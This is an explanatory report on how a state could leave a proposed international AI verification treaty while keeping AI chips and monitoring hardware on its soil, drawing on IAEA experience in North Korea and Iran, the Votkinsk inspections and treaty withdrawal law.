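# When a state leaves an AI verification agreement and keeps the hardware on its territory

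## What hardware would an AI agreement place inside a member state, and who would control it?

An AI verification agreement is a proposed treaty in which states limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence and let one another check compliance. In most designs, part of the checking is done with equipment. AI chips would run in data centres that their owners have declared, and devices in the same buildings would record or restrict what the chips do. Much of this equipment would be inside member states. No such agreement was in force in December 2026, so the evidence on how one might end comes from draft treaties, engineering studies, formal models and the record of older arms control treaties.

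Suppose a state joins such an agreement with 100,000 AI chips on its territory. Domestic companies bought the chips and run them. Recorders that the treaty's parties built together sit in sealed cases on the network cables between the chips, and foreign inspectors visit. After three years the government announces that it is leaving, and the inspectors go home. The chips and recorders stay where they are, in buildings guarded by the state's own police. The other parties no longer learn what the chips compute. The government can use all 100,000 chips for whatever the agreement forbade, and its engineers can take the recorders apart.

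The state in this example is the *host state*, meaning the state that has hardware covered by the agreement on its territory. *Hosted hardware* means all such hardware, both the AI chips and the *verification devices* meant to show other parties what the chips are doing.

### Why the proposals regulate computing power

An advanced AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power (often called "compute"). Data and algorithms can cross a border on a memory stick, but computing power comes from physical machines. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that this makes verifiable controls easier to place on computing power than on data or algorithms. The relevant machines are AI chips, which are processors specialised for the multiplications and additions inside a neural network. They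 outperform ordinary processors by so much that a developer could hardly avoid a rule on AI chips by buying ordinary ones instead.

Treaty drafters need units for both computation and hardware. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers, and the size of a training run (the process that produces a model) is the total number of FLOP it uses. Because chips differ in speed, hardware is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format usually used for training. A chip twice as fast counts as two. If the 100,000 chips in the example are H100s running at 40% of their peak, they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or 3.5 × 10^26 in a hundred days. Drafters can therefore set a limit in FLOP and convert it into chips and days. The draft agreement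 on superintelligence by Aaron Scher and colleagues uses both units.

The number of chips needed to produce a forbidden model changes over time. Harack and colleagues base their analysis on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of computing power can produce. A stock of chips that was too small for a forbidden model when the treaty took effect might then be enough a few years later, with no chips added.

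They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a treaty would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that rules on the most advanced models do not intrude on smaller users. If dispersed training does become practical, a departing state could pool chips from dozens of modest sites, including sites that a treaty limited to such large-scale use never covered.

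### The kinds of hosted hardware

The AI chips perform the computations that the treaty regulates, and they can run without anyone's permission unless they have been built to require it. The rest of the hosted hardware monitors or restricts the chips. It has to be near them because outsiders cannot reliably determine from a distance what a chip is computing. Satellite images can show that a state is building a data centre and its power lines, but Harack and colleagues consider such unilateral methods of limited use for checking compliance with rules on the computations inside.

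A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that train it exchange data constantly. A network recorder, or tap, copies this traffic so that it can be checked against the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues suggest that engineers could add taps to chips already in service, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. They also describe cruder sensors, such as power meters, that would help inspectors estimate a site's total computing and check whether the declared jobs account for all of it.

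Sealed enclosures protect chips and recorders from the people who work beside them. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the parts that engineers still have to design and manufacture. A seal that only reveals tampering deters the operator because a broken seal would count as evidence of a treaty violation. Once a host has announced that it is leaving, it has no reason to fear that evidence, and the enclosure is useful only to the extent that it physically resists opening or destroys the secrets inside when someone forces it.

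Security functions can also be built into the AI chip itself. Secure boot lets a chip start only with software that carries an approved digital signature. Confidential Computing shields data from the machine's operator and can issue signed statements about the software that is running. Some versions of these features are already common because they help against ordinary hackers, and Baker and colleagues think they could eventually give the fullest view of what a chip does. But a state would have to trust a security feature that a company under a rival's jurisdiction may have designed or manufactured, and chips with inadequate security might have to be replaced. A *flexHEG* (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a proposed secure processor that would be attached to an AI chip and could prove what the chip did or enforce rules on it.

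The records then have to go somewhere for analysis. The inspecting state wants to know what the chips computed, but the host does not want a rival to read its companies' models or its army's data. Harack and colleagues therefore propose combining narrow-purpose verification devices inside ordinary data centres with a *mutually verified data centre*, which both sides have inspected and trust, and which checks the records without revealing the secrets in them.

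In outline, an operator declares a computing job, and devices on its premises record traces of what the chips do. The encrypted traces go to the mutually verified data centre, where machines compare them with the declaration, for instance by repeating part of the job to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues describe this check in some detail. The inspecting state receives only the verdict.

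All of this is still at the design stage. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, are also optimistic about the long run, but caution that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested, and that states could probably circumvent the chip-based and device-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

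### Ownership, possession and keys

Controlling a piece of hosted hardware can mean owning it, having it in one's building or holding the cryptographic keys for it. Different parties can do each of these, and no treaty has settled who would. A cryptographic key is a secret number. A recorder uses one to sign its logs so that the other parties can tell the logs are genuine. Other keys open encrypted records, approve new software or allow a chip to keep running. The table shows what the designs make likely and what they leave open.

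| Hosted hardware | Legal ownership | Physical possession under the agreement | Control of the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in declared data centres | Usually the company or agency that bought them; a foreign owner if leased | Operator in the host state | Operator, unless the design reserves a key for other parties |
| Network recorders and sensors | Open: host, other parties or a treaty body | Host's data centre, with access for inspectors | Signing key inside the device; keys for reading records held jointly or by the inspecting side |
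| Sealed enclosures | Open, as for recorders | Host's data centre, with access for inspectors | None for a mechanical seal; inspecting side for an electronic one |
| Processors on or beside the chip | Normally the owner of the chip | Same operator as the chip | Manufacturer today; possibly several parties jointly under a treaty |
| Mutually verified data centre | Open: joint ownership or a treaty body | State on whose territory it stands, with both sides present | Both sides jointly |

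While the agreement is in force, the host's operators have physical possession of the chips, but inspectors, seals and the treaty's rules limit what they can do with them. When the host leaves, its possession immediately becomes exclusive. This applies to both mutually verified and commercial data centres on its territory.

A state can leave the agreement and keep the chips without any change in who owns them. Domestic companies that owned chips would still own them, and a foreign lessor or treaty body would still have a claim to the return of its chips or to compensation. That claim may be worth something in a negotiation or a court, but it does not stop the chips from running.

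Withholding a key can stop a chip from running only if its designers built it to require one. An ordinary AI chip with a recorder on its network cable works just as well after somebody unplugs the recorder. A chip with an expiring operating licence needs a fresh signature from abroad, so possessing the chip is not enough to keep it running. If the secret key is stored in a device in the host's building, control of the chip depends on whether the host's engineers can extract the key or replace the part that checks for it.

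Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action so that no single state can switch off another's data centres. If approval must be unanimous and the host is one of those parties, a departing host can block a shutdown command. But if the chips stop by default and need a joint signature to keep running, the host cannot keep them running alone. Drafters who require joint approval to prevent abuse during the life of the agreement therefore also have to decide what happens to a state's vote when it leaves.

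One party to an agreement may supply AI chips to another. A state that receives chips as a reward for joining still has them after it leaves. Harack and colleagues count chip sharing among the agreements that states could already verify within political limits, but they think the risk that the recipient later misuses the chips decides whether a supplier will agree. They expect privacy-preserving verification to reduce that risk only marginally.

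### Open exit and secret violation

A host can stop complying in two ways. In an *open exit*, it announces its withdrawal or just stops complying without hiding it. In a *secret violation*, it breaks the rules while claiming to follow them, for example by running a forbidden training job under a false description or by hiding a data centre.

Most research on AI verification is about secret violation. Baker and colleagues define an internationally effective system as one that works even against states determined to conceal what they do. They divide the task into confirming that declared computing is what the operator says it is and confirming that nobody is doing undeclared large-scale computing. Such a system has little to detect when a state leaves openly, because everyone already knows that the state has stopped complying. The other members need to know how far the state can get and how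 soon.

*Breakout time is* how long a state needs, after it stops complying, to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. The *response window* is how long the other parties have to act before a breakout gives the leaving state a lasting advantage. A verification system that catches every violation within a week would not by itself lengthen either period.

The two kinds of breach are harder to separate in practice. A host might stay in the treaty organisation but turn inspectors away, citing a security alert or a technical fault. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can define such a refusal as a procedural violation, and that the parties can presume it conceals a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Such a rule prevents the host from benefiting from delay. A host may also cheat secretly for as long as it can, then leave openly when discovery is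 near. Part of the breakout time will then have passed before it announces its withdrawal.

Some sources of information would remain after a state openly left the agreement. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, of which three rely on chips or attached devices and three on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The host can end the interviews and disconnect the devices on the day it leaves. Intelligence agencies can continue without the host's permission, but they would have to try to learn from outside what the devices were installed to show.

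### The state of diplomacy in December 2026

Governments have not come near an agreement of this kind. The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, spent 2026 setting up ways to talk. Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum by DigiChina at Stanford, was more guarded about how much the new channels would achieve.

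In September the US and China held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, where the two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with a further round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the next summit, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalled Trump saying in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American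 lead. It also reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account records no agreement on AI. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had explained by late November how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A further meeting was due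 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These announcements do not oblige either state to declare its chips, admit an inspector or install a device. American hardware policy instead relied on denying China advanced chips. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few because China was trying to build its own chips.

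If that continues, the hardware hosted in China under some later agreement would be mostly Chinese chips, and Chinese companies would control their security features and manufacturer's keys. The United States would then have little reason to rely on anything built into the chips, and would have to depend on separate devices, located in Chinese buildings, that both sides had vetted.

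## What happened when states left agreements with inspection equipment on their soil?

States have ended nuclear agreements while another party's monitoring equipment was still in their buildings. North Korea disabled the equipment, and Iran ordered its removal. Both kept the nuclear material and machinery it had monitored. At the Russian missile plant in Votkinsk, American inspectors packed up and left when a treaty expired. Russia later withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty but said it would leave the treaty's sensors running.

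### North Korea, 2002 to 2009

The inspectors in North Korea worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and related plants at Yongbyon, and the United States agreed to arrange for modern power reactors in return. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to check the freeze. According to a January 2003 IAEA account, they had put metal seals on material and machinery, and 15 cameras ran around the clock.

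The most dangerous material was the more than 8,000 spent fuel rods stored in a pond beside the reactor. They contained plutonium that a reprocessing plant on the same site could extract. The seals and cameras could reveal that somebody had moved the rods but could not prevent it.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium that supplied fuel oil under the deal suspended deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would act on its own if the agency did not.

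The dates below come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), written the day before the last two inspectors left, and from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The fact sheet dates the first cutting of seals to 22 December, a day later than the inspectors reported.

| Date | Event | Days since North Korea first cut seals |
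|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2002 | North Korea cuts most seals at the reactor and disables cameras | 0 |
| 22 December | It cuts all seals and disables all cameras at the spent fuel pond | 1 |
| 23–24 December | It does the same at the reprocessing plant | 2–3 |
| 31 December | The last inspectors leave | 10 |
| 6 January 2003 | The IAEA's board calls on North Korea to cooperate | 16 |
| 11 January | North Korea's announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) takes effect, by its own account | 21 |
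| 12 February | The board refers the matter to the UN Security Council | 53 |
| 9 April | The Security Council expresses "concern" | 109 |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea carries out its first nuclear test | 1,388 |
| 14 October 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions in Resolution 1718 | 1,393 |

Detecting North Korea's exit took no sophisticated verification system, because inspectors were in the room while North Korean staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. The inspectors collected the cut seals and every tape and video card, so the IAEA had a complete record up to the last days of December 2002. North Korea kept the fuel rods, the reactor and the reprocessing plant. From then on, the IAEA could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material.

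For two weeks beforehand, North Korea and the agency had argued by letter about which agreement covered the equipment. North Korea said that the freeze was between itself and the United States, and that the cameras could be removed when the freeze ended. The agency answered that North Korea's separate safeguards agreement under the NPT also required many of them. On 21 December it sent a list of the equipment that had to stay, but North Korea ignored it.

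Other governments negotiated with North Korea between 2003 and 2006, and in September 2005 talks among six states led to a joint statement in which North Korea promised to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees. But North Korea had announced in October 2003 that it had finished reprocessing the rods, so a response meant to keep the plutonium in the pond had to work within months. In those months the Security Council only expressed concern. The parties to the NPT never issued an agreed statement on whether North Korea had left the treaty.

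Inspectors returned in July 2007 under a new agreement, confirmed that five facilities had shut down and applied new seals. The seals could show whether the plants stayed idle from then on, but not where the plutonium from the years without inspections had gone. In September 2008 North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant, and in April 2009 it ended all cooperation. This time the inspectors removed their equipment themselves before they left.

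### Iran's sealed recordings, 2021 and 2022

The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's uranium enrichment and gave the IAEA more access than its ordinary safeguards agreement with Iran provides. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran ended the extra monitoring in stages. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the deal's monitoring measures but left the equipment in place.

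The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes the compromise that followed. The cameras and sensors kept running, and inspectors serviced them every three months. Iran, rather than a neutral third party, kept the recordings under IAEA seal, and nobody at the agency could view them. If Iran returned to the deal, it would hand them over so that the agency could reconstruct what it had missed.

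Four months later, in June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the agency's equipment and destroyed data. The workshop made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran did not allow replacement cameras until December, and the agency could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

In June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran, and Iran demanded that inspectors remove the equipment. The IAEA (2022) reported that over three days inspectors took down all 27 cameras installed under the deal, an enrichment monitor at the Natanz plant and a flow monitor at a heavy-water plant. At the first sites they cleared, they stored the cameras and the recordings on site, again under seal. The recordings therefore stayed in Iran, whereas the inspectors in North Korea had taken theirs home.

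Around 40 other cameras stayed in place because they came under Iran's safeguards agreement rather than the 2015 deal, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Iran had treated the two agreements as separate, whereas North Korea had cut every seal at once. Drafters of an AI agreement could try to copy this separation by putting some of the verification devices under a second treaty with its own exit clause, but the two cases suggest that this works only while the host wants to stay in the second treaty.

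### Why a gap in the record stays a gap

Inspectors cannot weigh every cylinder of uranium every day. They measure each cylinder once, seal it or point a camera at it, and rely on the measurement for as long as the seal is intact and the recording has no breaks. The IAEA calls this unbroken chain of evidence *continuity of knowledge*.

If the chain breaks, inspectors can sometimes repair it by measuring again. That works for a stock, such as a store of uranium, if the host shows them all of it. It is harder to establish how much the host produced while monitoring was off. Suppose that cameras count the rotor tubes made in a centrifuge workshop that can make ten a day. The host switches the cameras off for 100 days and then allows new ones. The inspectors find 200 new tubes in the storeroom, but the workshop could have made 1,000, so as many as 800 may be somewhere else. That maximum would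 have been ten higher for each further day without cameras. Although the new cameras will count every tube from the 101st day onwards, every later total will still be uncertain by up to 800.

Inspectors can narrow the range with purchase records, deliveries of raw material and interviews with staff, but much of that evidence comes from the host, the party under suspicion. After the removals of June 2022, the IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the stored data if its equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks. After a longer break, it would need much more stringent measures. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, later told the board that any new baseline would take considerable time and remain uncertain, and that the uncertainty would grow the longer the situation lasted. Even a full handover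 would have meant a great deal of work, because the stored video amounted to about a year and a half of footage, according to The Cipher Brief (2022).

Evidence can also be lost even when the material remains available to inspectors. In 1994 the IAEA wanted to establish whether the fuel in North Korea's reactor was the original load, as the government maintained, or whether an earlier load had already been used to make plutonium. North Korea removed the fuel hurriedly, in a way that prevented the agency from reconstructing the core's history. All the rods could still be counted afterwards, but that did not settle whether there had been an earlier load.

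A gap in a network recorder's log would be a loss of this second sort. At the rate worked out earlier, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a 30-day gap leaves about 10^26 FLOP unexplained. Returning inspectors might find every chip in its rack with the right serial number and still not know what the chips had computed. They could use electricity records to set an upper limit on the amount of computing, but not to tell a permitted job from a forbidden one. A trained model would also be harder to find than a hidden stock of centrifuges, which needs a hall and a power supply, because the model is a file that the host can copy and keep anywhere.

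### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Between 2022 and 2025 the IAEA could still inspect Iran's declared uranium under the ordinary safeguards agreement. The agency stopped its inspections on 13 June 2025, when Israel began twelve days of attacks on Iran, including its nuclear facilities. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

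Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on procedures for resuming inspections. By November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. Meanwhile, European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. Verification stopped again after the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026.

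The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reports that Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one other location with nuclear material. Since the new attacks, inspectors had worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the first attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A year later, the agency could not determine the stockpile's size, composition or location. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021.

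In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It could not tell what the vehicles carried. The 60% material would take up little space. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calculates that it would fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres across.

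Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, also writes that the agency has a count of the tagged cylinders from just before the strikes, sorted by quantity and enrichment level. If Iran granted access, inspectors could compare what they found with that list. They would be working among rubble and unexploded munitions, with some of the uranium possibly scattered as dust. Doubts might remain about whether a missing cylinder had burst or been moved.

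The IAEA has no inspection record for one Iranian enrichment plant. Iran declared the new facility, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

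By then the standoff had lasted 17 months. The EU complained to the board that the agency had been unable to carry out a single inspection in Iran during the quarter before the board's September meeting. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in mid-September, and these were the only inspections of the following quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Four Western powers accused Iran of stonewalling, since no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out. Iran answered that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the American president threatened further attacks on its nuclear sites. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (Associated Press, 2026), Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and professed a "firm commitment"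 to resume safeguards once conditions allowed.

Iran remains a party to the NPT rather than openly withdrawing, and describes its refusal as a temporary result of war. The agency insists that no circumstances can suspend the safeguards agreement. An AI host could take the same position as Iran after a cyberattack or a strike on its data centres. The strikes on Iran also came before the loss of access and were a large part of its cause. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that the agency knew to be operating, and the outside world lost track of the uranium those plants had already produced. A state that considers bombing data centres to stop a breakout would face a similar trade-off, since it would lose the information that recorders and inspectors could still have provided about the surviving chips.

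### Votkinsk and the test-ban stations

The United States monitored the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia's Ural region, for 21 years. American inspectors arrived in 1988 under a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and watched the factory gate day and night to check that no banned missile left. They had equipment to measure railway wagons and lorries, and an X-ray machine to look inside large containers. The monitoring later continued under the START treaty on long-range weapons. The inspectors left when that treaty expired on 5 December 2009.

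Russia kept its factory, which it had always owned and where it made missiles legally. The United States could no longer watch the factory gate, but it could still observe finished long-range missiles, which are kept in silos, on large vehicles or in submarines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that some treaties between Washington and Moscow had relied on satellites alone, presumably with help from spies. A successor treaty, New START, took effect in February 2011. It required Russia to give notice when new missiles left the plant but did not bring back the permanent inspectors.

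No treaty inspections took place for 14 months, and neither side tried to exploit this. Both had known the expiry date for 15 years and were negotiating a replacement. A year of unobserved production would also have changed little between two states with thousands of warheads each. For AI, 14 months might be longer than the breakout time, so an agreement that expired could be as dangerous as one that a host denounced.

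Russia's handling of its nuclear test-ban monitoring stations is the closest case of a host renouncing a commitment and leaving the sensors on. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its signatories built a worldwide network of some 300 stations that detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion. More than 30 of the network's facilities are in Russia, and Russian institutions run them and send the data to Vienna. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification but remained a signatory, and it announced that its stations would keep operating and sharing data.

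Russia had self-interested reasons to leave its monitoring stations on. In return, it receives data from the whole network, including stations near American and Chinese test sites. Switching its own stations off would also have been of limited use for hiding an underground explosion, because the shock travels through the earth to instruments in other countries.

Russia nonetheless controls the stations. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a missile testing range on the White Sea, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped transmitting for days. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary. Some of the stations later resumed transmitting and sent the measurements they had recorded while the connection was down, which filled part of the gap. A network recorder in a data centre could also be built to keep recording when its connection is down, but the host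 would have to leave it plugged in.

### How far the nuclear record carries over to AI chips

To build a weapon, North Korea needed the fuel at Yongbyon and the plant that could process it, not the cameras. Even with both, it took almost four years from cutting the first seal to conducting a nuclear test. AI chips serve as both fuel and plant. The agreement monitors them, and the host would use the same chips to break out. If it has the software, staff and electricity, it can start a forbidden training run the day it leaves. The nuclear timetable is therefore a poor guide to AI breakout time, and is probably too long.

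There is also no arms control precedent, nuclear or otherwise, for removing verification functions that are on the chip itself. A North Korean technician could cut a seal without damaging the fuel rod beneath it, but whether a host could remove a monitoring processor from an AI chip and still have a working chip is an engineering question.

Chips also lose their usefulness faster than nuclear material, and this difference is to the host's disadvantage. Half of a quantity of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and Iran's missing uranium will be as usable in ten years as it is now. Chips break down, need spare parts and fall behind newer chips. Slow measures, such as cutting off supplies, should therefore be more effective against a stock of chips than they were against North Korea's plutonium. They would not affect an AI model that the host had already trained.

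Baker finds similarities between nuclear and AI verification. In both, a treaty would bind companies as well as governments, inspectors would face well-resourced opponents, and states would want to protect secrets while outsiders took inventories of equipment with civilian uses. He also reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failure, whereas an earlier, weaker one repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites. That record is encouraging for detecting secret violations, but it has little bearing on what happens when a state leaves an agreement openly.

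AI may differ from nuclear arms control more in its incentives than in its verification techniques. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. If a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leading state would have less reason to accept restraint. Leaving an agreement would also be more tempting than it was for North Korea, whose bomb gave it a deterrent but no prospect of overtaking the United States.

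Four cases are too few to estimate a probability, and these were chosen because they are well documented and involved equipment on a host's soil. Most states with IAEA cameras have never expelled an inspector, and North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The two hosts that shut inspectors out were also unusual. The IAEA had declared North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement nine years before the seals came off, and Iran had long-running disputes with the agency over undeclared material. Both were much weaker than the states trying to restrain them. Neither had a veto in the Security Council, unlike the United States and China, the states most likely to host the majority of AI chips under an agreement.

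## What notice must a leaving state give, and must it hand the hardware over?

A state that gives notice of withdrawal stays bound by the treaty until the notice period ends, so inspectors keep their right of entry, the recorders must keep running, and the limits on computing still apply. The state's obligations after that depend almost entirely on the treaty's text, because neither general treaty law nor the usual arms control exit clause deals with hardware.

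### The general law of leaving a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the text as customary law, which binds states because they generally treat it as binding.

Under Article 54, a state can leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that an attempt to leave that ignores the treaty's conditions has no legal effect. The state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops complying.

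Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. A state cannot leave one unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and then it must give 12 months' notice. The article was a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the UN commission that drafted the convention, wanted to list disarmament treaties among those that continue indefinitely, according to Helfer, but the final text left out his list. An AI agreement with no exit clause would therefore invite a dispute about whether any state could leave. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave a human rights covenant that has no exit clause, and the UN Secretary-General took the position that it needed the consent of every other party.

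Unless the drafters allow otherwise, a state can also withdraw only from the whole treaty, so a host could not renounce the inspections and keep its entitlement to chips.

Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they have yet to perform. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that the article might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A host would struggle to argue that this was unforeseen, since fear of being overtaken would have shaped the negotiations.

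Under Article 70, a state that leaves lawfully no longer has to perform the treaty, but rights and legal situations the treaty has already created stay as they were, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A treaty body that owns a network recorder therefore still owns it after the host leaves, but the host no longer has to let anyone in to service or collect it, unless the drafters extended that duty. Helfer (2010) adds in *Exiting Custom* that the state stays responsible for violations it committed before the exit took effect.

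### The "supreme interests" clause

Arms control treaties usually have an exit clause, and many use the same formula. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and state what the events were. The state judges for itself whether the events meet this test, and nobody has to approve its decision. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states.

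Whether North Korea validly left the NPT depends partly on how its notice period is counted. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it lifted the suspension and argued that only one day of notice remained. The opposing view is that the treaty has no provision for pausing a notice, so North Korea had to start again and could not have left before April. Finke reports that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States regards North Korea as in violation of the treaty.

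If North Korea is still a party to the NPT, its weapons are illegal under the treaty and it still owes the IAEA access to its nuclear material. That gives other governments a legal ground for their demands, but North Korea has never let inspectors back into the reprocessing plant because of the legal argument alone.

A state can also avoid the notice period by suspending its participation instead of withdrawing. Russia did this in 2023 with New START, whose exit clause required three months' notice.

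### Article XV: a year's notice and no chips left behind

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further than the NPT. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and bring every set of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. The owners would keep legal title to their chips.

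Article XV of the draft keeps the supreme-interests formula but does not require the state to explain which events it means. The leaving state must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates verification. During those months, it must help that body and the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, certify that it will be unable to build AI above the agreement's limits after it leaves. It must move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country to a custodian the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can still face the "protective actions" of Article XII, which range from sabotage to military strikes.

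The drafters want almost all the hardware removed because a certificate that the state cannot exceed the limit would be worthless if even a few per cent of the chips stayed behind. The host in the opening example, with its 100,000 H100s, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, whereas a single cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years. Clusters of 16 or fewer are a possible loophole, because the specific duty to remove hardware does not cover them and a state could combine them after leaving.

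Scher and colleagues write that these measures go beyond what they readily found in existing withdrawal clauses. A leaving state that obeyed Article XV would lose even the chips that hospitals and companies had used for permitted purposes, so it would end up with less AI than if it had stayed. That should deter a government that wants to leave over an unrelated quarrel, but one that wants to leave in order to use the chips would have no reason to obey. The drafters themselves point to North Korea, which sanctions failed to stop.

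Article XV does not settle whether removing the hardware is a condition of leaving or a separate duty that falls due before the exit. The difference matters if a host gives proper notice, waits 12 months and keeps the chips. If removal is a condition, then under Helfer's rule the withdrawal fails and the state is still a member, bound by the limit on training. If it is a separate duty, the state leaves when the 12 months end and is released from the limit, but owes the other members reparation for the breach. The drafters could remove the doubt with one sentence making the withdrawal take effect only when the Coalition Technical Body certifies the removal. The host would still have the chips, but it could not lawfully use them for a forbidden training run.

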